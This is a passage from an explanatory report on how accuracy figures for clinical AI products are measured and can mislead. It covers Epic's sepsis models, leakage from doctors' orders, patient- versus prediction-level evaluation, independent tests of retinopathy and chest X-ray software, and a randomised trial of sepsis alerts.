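Doctors' actions alone can be very informative about patients' outcomes. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on basic admission details and the first day's billing charges from 42.9 million hospital stays. The charges show which tests doctors ordered but not the results. The model for deaths in hospital reached an AUROC of 0.89, while a published model with access to full records had reached 0.95. The comparison is rough because the two models used different patients, but a model can evidently achieve most of that performance by learning what worried doctors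 do.

*Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* describes a cruder form of leakage, in which models predict the outcome of a hospital stay from diagnosis codes that staff finalise only after discharge. For example, some models meant to predict whether a patient will die use the code for brain death.

Leakage explains only part of the fall to 0.47. The model also has less data early in a stay. Sepsis patients had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, personal details and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If the earlier cut-off lowered the AUROC of Epic's model by the same 0.09, it accounts for more than half of that model's 0.15 drop, leaving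 about 0.06 for leakage.

The results for separate orders also fit a mixture of causes. The AUROC was 0.53 when the researchers counted only scores from before a blood culture, which doctors may order when they strongly suspect sepsis, and 0.61 when they counted only scores from before an order for fluids. Fewer than a third of sepsis patients had an order for fluids, usually at about the time they met the sepsis criteria, so that cut-off removed few scores. The study covers one hospital, and an order is only a proxy for what a doctor was thinking.

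### The redesigned model before treatment

The redesigned model seems to depend less on doctors' actions. In the four-system study, its AUROC fell only slightly when Wong and colleagues stopped counting at the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order. Sayon Dutta and colleagues got a mixed result in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They ran a silent trial of the model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, after training it on the group's own patients. Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the AUROC was 0.89. It did not fall when they excluded scores recorded after the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but dropped to 0.75 when they excluded those recorded after the first lactate order.

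Under Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues excluded scores from after orders for cultures and antibiotics, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. They dated Sepsis-3 to the culture or antibiotics that helped to define it, and their main analysis already ignored scores from after that time, so the exclusions would have removed little. Under SEP-1, a federal definition that dates sepsis to signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction, the same exclusions lowered the AUROC slightly.

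The drop in AUROC before lactate orders is hard to interpret for a different reason. Dutta and colleagues also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which roughly averages the PPV over all levels of sensitivity and tends to rise with the base rate. The AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38 while the AUROC fell. If the model had only lost useful information, both measures should have fallen. Most likely, the exclusion also changed which patients were in the test, leaving a group in which sepsis was more common and harder to pick out. If so, the AUROC of 0.75 reflects the change in patients as well as any leakage.

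Dutta and colleagues conclude that the model did not perform significantly worse before clinicians recognised sepsis, but this is hard to reconcile with their own lactate result. The four-system study supports that conclusion better because it dated sepsis to when patients first met the Sepsis-3 criteria and then moved the cut-off to the earliest of the three kinds of order.

### Counting patients and counting predictions

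All the AUROCs so far in this section come from counting by patient, which reduces each stay to its highest score. The reasoning is that an alert goes off the first time a score passes the threshold, so the highest score determines whether the patient ever triggers one. Marcelle Tuttle and colleagues compared this method with one that judges each prediction separately in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

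In a hypothetical example with two patients and an alert threshold of 25, Patient A develops sepsis 24 hours after arriving. Patient B never has sepsis and goes home after 12 hours.

| Hours after arrival | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A's score | 60 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Patient B's score | 22 | 10 | gone home | gone home |

To count by patient, Tuttle and colleagues used each case's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis and each non-case's highest score over the whole stay. Patient A, who has sepsis, gets a score of 30, and patient B, who does not, gets 22. A ranks above B, so the AUROC is 1. Only A passes the threshold, so the PPV is 100%.

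Counting by prediction means checking whether sepsis followed each score within eight hours. Only A's score of 30 at hour 20 is a true case. The other five scores (60, 20, 40, 22 and 10) are non-cases, and 30 is higher than three of them, so the AUROC is 0.6. The scores of 60, 40 and 30 all trigger alerts, but only one is correct, so the PPV is 33%. Counting by patient hid the two false alarms because they occurred in a patient who later had sepsis.

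Hospitals often mute further alerts for a while after one goes off. With eight hours of muting, the alert at hour 15 would silence the one at hour 20. Staff would see two alerts for A, both too early to count as correct, and none in the eight hours before sepsis.

The real records showed a similar contrast. Tuttle and colleagues studied 31,951 hospitalisations at three Boston-area hospitals between August and October 2024, with alerts hidden from staff. They used Epic's redesigned model as supplied, without local training. Counted by patient, its AUROC was 0.86, at the top of Epic's own range, and its PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. Counted by prediction, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. With eight hours of muting, the AUROC fell to 0.53, close to guessing.

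The 0.53 partly reflects how the researchers scored periods without alerts. According to the study's supplement, if an earlier alert had muted the model, they counted the lack of a new alert in the hours before sepsis as a miss, even though staff might already have been watching the patient because of the earlier one. Two hours after admission, alerts identified 200 of the 342 patients who would develop sepsis within the next eight hours. At 12 hours, they identified only 4 of 41. The 0.53 therefore mainly shows that later alerts add little, and is a poor guide to whether the model ever flagged the patient.

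The unmuted 0.62 also needs careful interpretation because of how Tuttle and colleagues calculated it. They averaged the AUROCs for each hour of the stay, giving more weight to hours with more patients. About 72% of sepsis began in the first 12 hours, but there are so many later hours that the average mostly reflects a period when few patients developed sepsis.

Counting by prediction does not always lower the AUROC so much. In the four-system study, the AUROC for sepsis within four hours was 0.82 to 0.92 by patient and 0.75 to 0.86 by prediction. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.89 by patient and 0.84 by prediction. Local training may account for some of the difference from Boston. Averaging hour by hour is also a harder test, because it compares patients only with others at the same point in their stay. With a single AUROC over all predictions, a model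 can also score better by giving higher scores soon after arrival, when most sepsis begins.

Tuttle and colleagues see faults in both methods. Counting by patient uses the time sepsis began to choose which score to keep, and no alert system has that information. It also measures sensitivity over eight hours and specificity over a whole stay, so the two do not belong on the same curve. Counting by prediction avoids these problems, but its results depend on how far ahead the researchers look, and doctors may find them harder to interpret.

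### How length of stay changes the highest score

Taking each patient's highest score usually gives higher scores to whichever group stays longer, because scores fluctuate and a patient with 300 of them is more likely to reach a high one by chance than a patient with 20. If patient B in the example had stayed another day and scored 35 once, B would have outranked A and the AUROC would have fallen from 1 to 0.

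In Boston the method favoured the model, because patients without sepsis stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, which left little time for a false alarm. *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite among 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin, where patients without sepsis tended to have more hours of scores than sepsis patients had before onset. When the researchers paired each patient without sepsis with a random sepsis patient and cut both records off the same number of hours after admission, the same model's AUROC based on highest scores rose by 0.08.

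The same effect may have exaggerated the first drop that Kamran and colleagues reported, from 0.87 to 0.62. When they included all scores, a typical sepsis patient had 268 hours to reach a high score and a typical patient without sepsis had 86. When they counted only scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria, the typical sepsis patient had 5 hours, while the others still had 86. Some of the drop would probably have occurred even if the model had ignored everything doctors did. The effect matters less for the comparison with the simpler model, because the researchers used the highest score for both models.

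### Three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how much the result depends on the definition of sepsis used as the label. They collected the redesigned model's scores for 198,494 visits to nine hospitals between March and August 2024 and checked them against three definitions. They had trained the model on the first, Sepsis-3. The second, SEP-1, is the basis for official reports on the quality of sepsis care. The third, the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), was designed for public health surveillance. It requires both sustained antibiotic treatment and organ dysfunction, to exclude patients who turn out not to have a serious infection.

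| Definition | Visits with sepsis | Median time from arrival to sepsis | AUROC, all visits | AUROC, admitted from emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASE | 3,881 (2.0%) | 1.7 hours | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 4.1 hours | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 5.8 hours | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The model had its highest AUROC on SEP-1, although it was not trained on that definition. One likely reason is that SEP-1 dates sepsis later than the other definitions do, which gives the model more measurements beforehand. The AUROCs in the table rise in the same order as the times. Another likely reason is that SEP-1 relies heavily on vital signs and laboratory results, which the model uses as inputs.

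AUPRC was highest under Sepsis-3, at 0.24, followed by SEP-1 at 0.16 and ASE at 0.11. More than twice as many visits met Sepsis-3 as SEP-1, and when more patients count as cases, more alerts count as correct. A vendor could advertise the best AUROC by choosing SEP-1 and the best PPV by choosing Sepsis-3, with the same software and patients.

The best definition depends on what it is used for. Judged against doctors' reviews of medical records, Sepsis-3's test for infection catches more true infections than ASE's but also flags more patients who have none. A hospital might accept those false positives if it wants to treat every possible case early, but not if it wants to count its sepsis deaths.

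### Patients who are easy to rule out

The last column of the table covers only patients admitted from the emergency department. They accounted for about a fifth of all visits but three quarters of the Sepsis-3 cases. In this group the AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. In another 68% of visits, the patient went home from the emergency department, and only about 0.3% of these patients had sepsis. Many of them would have had minor complaints and normal vital signs, which makes it easy for a model to score them below someone with sepsis.

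The effect on the AUROC is simple arithmetic. With two kinds of non-case, it is a weighted average:

AUROC = (share of easy non-cases × chance of outranking one) + (share of hard non-cases × chance of outranking one)

About 70% of the patients without sepsis at Mass General Brigham went home from the emergency department. Suppose the model scores sepsis patients, on average, higher than 95% of that group but only 75% of the other patients without sepsis. The AUROC is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.89. The 95% is an assumption chosen to match the overall result, but it shows how a model that is mediocre on difficult patients can reach 0.89. If the hospital stopped running the model on people it was about to send home, the AUROC would fall towards 0.75, although doctors on the wards would notice no difference.

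PPV can rise when AUROC falls. Dutta and colleagues found that, for all visits, the threshold with the best balance of sensitivity and specificity gave a PPV of 11.4%. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, AUROC was worse, but the best-balanced threshold gave a PPV of 19.5% because sepsis was over three times as common. However, that threshold would have triggered alerts for more than a third of these patients.

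The model also ranked patients less accurately in settings where they were sicker. For sepsis within eight hours, its AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Dutta and colleagues call this risk compression. Nearly everyone in intensive care has abnormal readings, so the model has less to distinguish patients by and their scores bunch together. In Boston, Tuttle and colleagues found a similar pattern by age, with an AUROC of 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. This may also partly explain why Epic's models have done worse at hospitals that treat the most complicated cases.

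Researchers can make non-cases easier to identify without adding any patients, by scoring people without sepsis shortly before discharge, when they are healthiest. Do and colleagues tested this on American intensive care records, scoring sepsis patients six hours before onset. The AUROC fell by 0.14 when they scored the comparison patients at a matched earlier time instead of at the end of their stay.

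### Questions to ask about an accuracy figure

A buyer can start by asking when the tester stopped counting scores and what staff had already done by then. If the count ran to discharge, the figure mixes prediction with detection. The same question applies to software that checks a language model's output as it is written. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) points out that such a monitor can score well by firing once the failure is visible.

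Some ways of testing sepsis models also rely on predictions that no one could have made in real time. Lauritsen, Thiesson and colleagues (2021), in *The Framing of machine learning risk prediction models*, set up sepsis prediction in four ways using the same hospital data, and trained five kinds of model for each. The best AUROC, 0.91, came from predicting at a fixed interval before sepsis began, which a hospital cannot do because it doesn't know in advance when sepsis will begin. Predictions at regular intervals, which a hospital could use, reached 0.76 at best.

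The buyer needs to know whether a PPV was counted by patient or by alert. According to Do and colleagues, a PPV counted by patient describes people who crossed the threshold at some point in their stay. A nurse looking at an alert needs to know the chance that sepsis will follow within the next few hours, and the tester should choose the number of hours based on what the nurse can do in that time. If the hospital plans to mute repeat alerts, the test should mute them too. The buyer should also ask how much warning the correct alerts gave, which in Boston was a median of two hours.

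The buyer should also find out which definition of sepsis the tester used, whether it depends on doctors' orders, and whether the vendor trained the model on the same definition. The tester should say how many of the patients without sepsis nobody would have worried about, and report AUROC and PPV separately for the patients staff are usually unsure about.

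## Pooled reviews and head-to-head tests of clinical products

Pooled reviews combine the published tests of a product, and head-to-head tests compare several companies' products on the same patients. Both are a better guide to how often vendors' figures fail than the Epic sepsis model, which became famous because it did badly.

### Epic's figures for six models

Patel and colleagues found 22 peer-reviewed studies, published between January 2018 and August 2025, that reported outside tests of Epic's prediction tools. The studies covered more than 2.3 million patients. Six models had both an outside test and a figure from Epic.

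| What the model predicts | Studies | Patients or visits | AUROC in outside tests | Epic's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 7 | 542,983 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis | 3 | 922,754 | 0.65 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission | 5 | 145,595 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Death within a year (end-of-life index) | 3 | 217,885 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Missed appointments | 2 | 93,863 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
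| Death in intensive care | 1 | 63,775 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

The outside figure is lower in every row, and Patel and colleagues conclude that Epic's figures appear to overestimate performance. But the gap is only 0.01 for deterioration and for deaths in intensive care. Researchers tested the deterioration model on 15 groups of patients. Eleven of the results fell within the confidence interval for Epic's own three sites (0.75 to 0.84), and one was higher.

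The readmission gap is small and may come entirely from the choice of patients. One of the seven groups in that average was 467 people receiving antibiotics by infusion or injection outside hospital, for whom the model had an AUROC of 0.51. Another group was cancer patients, and a third came from a Swiss hospital. The other four were general admissions to American hospitals, with AUROCs that ranged from 0.71 to 0.76 and averaged 0.73, the same as Epic's figure.

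The end-of-life average is misleading for a similar reason. Patel and colleagues used a random-effects model, the usual method when studies differ by more than chance would explain. When the differences are large, this method gives every study nearly the same weight, whatever its size. One study covered 215,731 people aged 65 or over and found an AUROC of 0.82. The other two covered a total of 2,154 cancer patients and found 0.73 and 0.71. These two studies had about 1% of the patients but roughly two thirds of the weight in the average. It is fairer to compare the large study's 0.82 with Epic's 0.89, which is still a shortfall. If Epic's test included younger adults, who are easy to rule out, that would explain some of the remaining gap.

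The model for predicting missed appointments did worse in the larger, more typical group, scoring 0.58 on 92,457 primary care patients and 0.65 on 1,406 people with HIV. The primary care score is 0.19 below Epic's figure. That gap is bigger than the one for sepsis, although a missed appointment matters less than a missed case of sepsis.

For comparable patients, Epic's figures were roughly right for three of the six models, somewhat too high for the end-of-life index, and far too high for sepsis and missed appointments. That is a better record than the sepsis model alone would suggest, but we can't estimate the whole market's failure rate from six products made by one company.

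Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. Its spokesperson told TechTarget, in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, that hospitals can train the current sepsis model on local data, and pointed to the four-system test of 2026. That test appeared after the review's search ended, and its results matched Epic's figure. The reply is relevant to a hospital choosing a product now, but it doesn't make Epic's earlier figures more credible, because those described the first-generation models that hospitals were then installing.

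False alarms were common even when the AUROC was accurate. In the largest study of the deterioration model, a threshold that caught half of the deteriorating patients had a PPV of 6%, and a stricter threshold that caught about a quarter of them had a PPV of 14%.

### Differences between hospitals

For all five models with more than one study, the results varied far more than chance would explain. Researchers call this heterogeneity and usually measure it with a statistic called I². The calculation starts by adding up how far each result lies from the average, relative to that result's own margin of error:

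Q = Σ ((result − average) / standard error)²

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Here k is the number of results. If the results differ only by chance, Q is about k − 1 and I² is about zero. For the sepsis model, k is 11 and I² is 99.7%, so Q was around 3,300, compared with about 10 expected from chance alone. I² was at least 93% for the other four models.

A high I² does not mean that the differences are large. In studies of tens of thousands of patients the standard errors are tiny, so even modest differences push I² towards 100%. A hospital needs to know how far its own result might lie from the average, and the published AUROCs allow a rough estimate:

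range for the average = mean ± t × s / √k

range for the next hospital = mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

The standard deviation of the 11 sepsis results, s, is 0.063, and t is about 2.2 for a 95% range. The first formula gives 0.61 to 0.69, close to the confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70 that Patel and colleagues report. The second gives 0.50 to 0.79. More studies would narrow the first range, but the second would stay wide as long as hospitals differ. A buyer who uses the reported confidence interval to forecast the result at one hospital will be far too confident.

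The same calculation for the deterioration model gives a range of about 0.66 to 0.91. Epic was right about the average, but an individual hospital could not have counted on 0.80.

Even these ranges apply only if the next hospital resembles those already studied. Nine of the 11 sepsis results came from a single network. The other two came from Michigan Medicine and cover overlapping periods, so some patients are probably counted twice. None of the 11 is above 0.72, although published results for the same model elsewhere reach 0.83.

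Thresholds also transfer poorly between patient groups. At an end-of-life score threshold of 45, the model had a sensitivity of 63% and a specificity of 70% in patients with metastatic cancer, compared with 23% and 98% in the large group of older adults.

### Seven retinopathy algorithms on veterans' photographs

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness. Many health systems regularly photograph diabetic patients' eyes, and several companies sell software that analyzes the photographs to determine who needs to see a specialist.

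Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) invited 23 companies to take part in their *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*. Five took part, submitting seven algorithms that all had regulatory approval or were already in clinical use somewhere. The 18 that did not take part included Google and Microsoft. The researchers had agreed beforehand to hide which result belonged to which company. Each company sent its software on a locked workstation, which the researchers ran offline and erased afterwards. Companies could ask about the cameras and image formats in advance and adjust their software.

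The test used 311,604 images from 23,724 veterans screened in Seattle and Atlanta. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%, measured against the original human grades. A commentary by Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, says these results were worse than those from the vendors' in-house tests. *Real-World Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most published studies of such software found sensitivities above 85%, though that review relied on a single reviewer.

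The 51% is less alarming given how broadly a case was defined. The veterans' service refers anyone with any retinopathy, however mild, and anyone whose photographs are unreadable. Of the 8,465 screening visits that should have led to a referral, 46% had unreadable photographs, 39% showed only mild disease, and 15% showed moderate or worse retinopathy. An algorithm could therefore score badly mainly by grading photographs that a human grader had rejected as unreadable.

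The human grades were imperfect too. Lee and colleagues had specialists regrade 735 visits without seeing the earlier grades. Against this stricter standard, the original graders had a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 84%. Algorithm G did about as well on both measures. Two others reached a sensitivity of 93% but raised more false alarms.

In the regraded sample, algorithm A had the best specificity, at 90%, but it missed 26% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage. The original graders missed none of these cases among readable photographs. The percentages and the p-value both correspond to 11 missed cases out of 43, so the true miss rate could be between about 15% and 40%. Even 15% would be unacceptable in a screening service. Because of the agreement with the companies, a clinic cannot tell from the study whether it uses algorithm A.

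### Eight products in the English screening programme

A later study in London published every result under the product's name. For *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025) invited 25 vendors, and eight took part. The study used about 1.2 million images from 202,886 consecutive screening visits in 2021 and 2022. No vendor had used these images to develop its software.

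Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues (2024), who built the test platform, describe it in *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images*. Vendors first received photographs from 1,000 old visits, without grades, to check that their software could read them. They then packaged the software to run offline on a secure hospital server. The researchers compared its output on this sample with that from the vendor's own computers, to guard against a faulty installation making a product look bad. Once the two matched, they ran the software on the full set. They stored the human grades separately and joined them to the results only afterwards.

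Getting from invitation to a verified installation took 96 to 460 days, partly because several vendors had built their products for the cloud and struggled to make them run offline.

Graders in England refer patients who have moderate or worse retinopathy, or signs of disease in the macula (the centre of the retina). The table shows how often each product flagged these patients and how often it flagged people with no visible disease.

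| Product | Patients needing referral flagged | Proliferative cases flagged | People with no visible disease flagged | All visits flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
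| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |

All eight products found at least 95% of proliferative cases, but they differed much more in how much work they would save. A human grader would still need to look at nearly three quarters of visits with NEC's software but fewer than a quarter with MONA's. MONA's software missed more patients, mostly people with mild retinopathy and signs of macular disease, who made up 76% of all those needing referral. Its sensitivity also fell from 90% in people under 30 to 76% in those aged 75 or over. The researchers think the likely reason is poor image quality in older people, for instance from cataracts.

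Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the products matched or beat the first human grader on moderate and advanced disease. The comparison favored the software, because a product got credit for flagging any retinopathy, while the graders got credit only if they judged that it needed referral. The graders judged that 95.8% of proliferative cases needed referral, but they noticed retinopathy in 98.4%, and only three products did better than that. But the graders also had an advantage, because the final grade used as the correct answer was partly based on theirs.

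These sensitivities are much higher than those in the veterans' study, but the two studies used different referral rules. A rough recalculation of the London results under the American rule, which counts mild retinopathy and unreadable photographs as cases, lowers the products' range from 84–99% to about 58–96%. MONA's sensitivity falls from 84% to 58%, while NEC's falls only from 99% to 96%. The rule therefore accounts for most of the difference between the weakest products in the two studies.

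Better photographs probably helped as well. London staff routinely dilate patients' pupils, and under 3% of visits had unreadable images, compared with 16% in Seattle, where dilation was not routine. The software tested in London was also newer. The companies behind OphtAI, EyeArt and Retmarker took part in both studies, but the first study did not name the products, so the results cannot show whether they improved.

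### Chest X-rays and bone age

Some radiology software has clearly done well in independent tests. *Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance for Radiograph Lung Nodule Detection and Bone Age Prediction* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2024) tested nine of 17 eligible products on images from seven Dutch hospitals, as part of Project AIR. Seven of the products detect lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. On 386 chest X-rays, four of these seven had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, better than the average of 0.81 for 17 human readers who each read a sample. The other three did not differ measurably from the readers.

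The remaining two products estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. Their typical errors were 0.57 and 0.63 years, compared with 0.68 for the human readers. The study found no difference between the products and the readers, although AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI* says in its opening that these two "fell short".

The Project AIR team keeps its main test images confidential, so vendors can't train on them before a second round. *Lung nodule detection on X-ray* (Besouw, 2024) announced such a round and invited the original vendors to submit updated versions. Repeating the test on the same images can show more clearly than a new test on different patients whether an update improved a product.

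*Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (2021) found that six of 12 products matched an expert reader of chest X-rays, and a seventh matched only a less experienced reader. Most products did significantly worse on people who had had tuberculosis before. Buyers can compare products across this study and Project AIR because both named them. Software from Lunit and Oxipit matched the expert on tuberculosis and beat Project AIR's readers on nodules, while Infervision's was weaker in both tests.

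*Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (2026) compares two chest X-ray products, identified only as vendor A and vendor B. On 1,707 X-rays, A was more sensitive to fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, while B had fewer false alarms for the same findings. The researchers used CT scans to identify abnormalities, but calculated sensitivity only for the 1,981 out of 3,573 that radiologists could also see on the X-ray. This is a fair test of how well software reads an X-ray, but a patient might care more about all 3,573. A product that found 80% of the visible abnormalities and none of the others would have found only 44% of the total.

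### Which products get tested

Many products have no published test. A 2021 review, *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, found no peer-reviewed paper for 64 of 100 commercial products. Noa Antonissen and colleagues later repeated the review with 173 products, as AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch team pinpoints key trends in radiology AI* reports. By 2023 the share with peer-reviewed evidence had risen from 36% to 66%, according to a summary of their paper in OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*. For software that reads tissue slides, *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology* found published external validation for 42% of 26 approved products. Products without published tests are probably weaker on average, because vendors with strong results have more reason to publish them, though an individual product may be as good as a tested one.

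The need for vendors' consent is a more obvious source of bias. Researchers at a hospital that already uses Epic's models can test them with the hospital's own records, but the retinopathy and Project AIR researchers had to ask vendors for the software. Five of 23 companies agreed in the veterans' study and eight of 25 in London. Fajtl and colleagues report that the reasons some companies gave for withdrawing from the London study included a lack of confidence that their software would perform well on the programme's images. Others could not meet the deadline or run their product offline, which does not indicate poor accuracy.

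This bias almost certainly makes the tested products look better than the market as a whole, but its size is unknown. Six of the eight London products had a sensitivity above 85%, the minimum the English programme sets for its human graders. The share of all 25 products that would pass could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the 17 untested products exceeds that minimum, to 92%, if all of them do.

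The veterans' study recruited a smaller share of vendors than the London study, which named every participant, even though it offered anonymity, which is meant to encourage vendors to take part. The London vendors had a stronger incentive because the English programme was a possible customer. Cleland and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the London study, argue that researchers should admit only companies that agree to be named in the published results, and should publish the list of companies they invited. They accept that this may put off vendors with weaker products. Vendors' reluctance to take part is less of a problem for guardrails that anyone can test through an ordinary online account.

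Taking part in a study can also improve a product's result. Vendors in both retinopathy studies could adapt their software to the images, and the London researchers helped them fix technical faults. A small clinic that installs the same software may get less help.

Publication bias can make products look better or worse than they are. Patel and colleagues warn that their averages may be too high because researchers may be less likely to publish disappointing results, or to report an AUROC when they do. But staff who are already unhappy with a product have more reason to test it, and finding that a widely used product fails is more newsworthy than finding that it performs as advertised. Researchers also tend to test products on the patients they treat, such as people with cancer or COVID-19, and several of the lowest scores for Epic's models came from such groups.

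Products have generally done better in tests that needed the vendor's consent than Epic's models have in tests that didn't need it. The consent requirement may explain part of the difference, but so may the task. Retinopathy and lung nodules are already present in the image, whereas most of Epic's models predict future events.

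## Trials of clinical alerts in use

The tests described so far measured how well a product identifies patients. Hospitals buy alerts in the hope that patients will do better, and an accurate alert can fail at that while a mediocre one succeeds. Roughly:

patients helped = true cases flagged × share not already being treated × share of alerts that staff act on × chance that acting sooner changes the outcome

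An accuracy study based on old records measures the first term and sometimes the second. At Michigan, Epic's first sepsis model flagged 843 patients with sepsis, of whom 183 had not received timely antibiotics. About 24 of those 183 would have been treated sooner if staff had acted on 13% of alerts, and about 134 if they had acted on 73%. The model's AUROC is 0.63 in both cases. The AUROC also leaves out the harm alerts can do by taking up staff time or prompting antibiotics for people who do not need them.

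A randomised trial can measure the overall effect of alerts on patients. The hospital runs the software on every patient but shows staff the alerts for only a randomly chosen half, then compares the two groups' outcomes. Such evidence is scarce. A 2025 review, *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, covered 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts in emergency departments, and only three had looked at real clinical outcomes.

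### Epic's first model at MetroHealth

MetroHealth, in Cleveland, ran a randomised trial of Epic's first model in its main emergency department. *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, 2021) describes the silent trial that came first. Over nine months, 1,644 emergency visits, or about six a day, had scores that reached a threshold of 5. Just over half of the alerts came before antibiotics, so staff would have had time to act on them.

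In the silent trial, the model had a sensitivity of 89.5% and a specificity of 68.4%. The sensitivity is far above the 33% found at Michigan, but MetroHealth used a lower threshold and gave the model an easier test. It counted only patients whom doctors already suspected of having an infection, and checked whether the model had flagged those who died or spent three days in intensive care.

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports on a trial of 598 patients from August to December 2019. The last digit of each patient's ID number decided whether staff saw the alert. When they did, it appeared as a flag on the department's tracking board, and the software also notified a pharmacist. For the other patients, the software recorded the alert silently. The table combines the paper's main results with figures from Tarabichi's earlier presentation.

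| | Alert shown (285 patients) | Alert hidden (313 patients) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 2.3 hours | 3.0 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 24.1 | 22.5 | 0.011 |
| Died in hospital | 13 (4.6%) | 25 (8.0%) | 0.086 |
| Back in hospital or emergency department within 28 days | 24.6% | 30.7% | 0.096 |

When staff could see the alerts, patients got antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner and spent more days at home. The trial was too small to settle whether fewer of them died, because the difference of 3.4 percentage points has a margin of error of about 3.9 points either way. Staff did not give antibiotics or fluids to more patients when they saw the alerts, though the hospital had worried they would. Epic supplied information about the model but otherwise had no role in the trial.

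A model that did badly in most accuracy studies seems to have helped patients in this department. Tarabichi's explanation, quoted by Case Western Reserve University, is that the accuracy studies had tested the score in isolation, whereas MetroHealth used it to support a team. This has some merit, but the trial cannot separate the model's contribution from the pharmacist's. With the alert visible, the median time from ordering antibiotics to giving them fell from 0.7 to 0.4 hours. The pharmacist was probably responsible for that reduction, because a prediction can prompt a doctor to order a drug but can't speed up its delivery after that.

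Sepsis models may also perform better at MetroHealth than elsewhere. When four health systems later tested Epic's redesigned model, MetroHealth had the highest AUROC. The trial is good evidence that the alert and the pharmacist together helped at one hospital, but weak evidence that the alert would help at Michigan.

### Epic's alert compared with simpler alerts

Comparing the model with a simpler alert is another way to measure what its predictions add. One health system installed Epic's model at one hospital, along with an on-screen guide to sepsis treatment. Three of its other hospitals had an alert based on SIRS, a checklist of signs of inflammation such as a fast pulse and an abnormal temperature.

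At the hospital with Epic's model, the median time from arrival to the first antibiotic was 3.3 hours, compared with 6.2 hours in an earlier period. The median at the three sister hospitals, which used a checklist, was 3.2 hours. The comparison was not randomised, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways, but it gives no sign that Epic's model sped up treatment more than the checklist did.

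Sepsis care has been improving anyway, so before-and-after results from sepsis programmes need to be checked against existing trends. Deaths among patients with serious infections fell at four British hospital trusts after the trusts introduced digital sepsis alerts. After researchers adjusted for patient mix and existing trends, only one trust had a statistically significant fall that they could link to the alert.

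Epic's model might still be worth having if it matched a checklist's results with fewer interruptions. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning model*, the director claims that it does. In the company's own analysis, the model was more sensitive than the SIRS checklist and flagged 27% fewer patients. A hospital could check that figure in a silent trial by running both alerts on the same patients.

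Reminders can improve care without predicting sepsis. *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* describes a randomised trial of a system that paged staff when a patient with suspected sepsis was at risk of missing the treatment recommended within three hours. More patients received the recommended care with the system. The trial was too small to show whether this saved lives, and many patients had no infection that a culture could detect.

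### Randomised trials of other alerts

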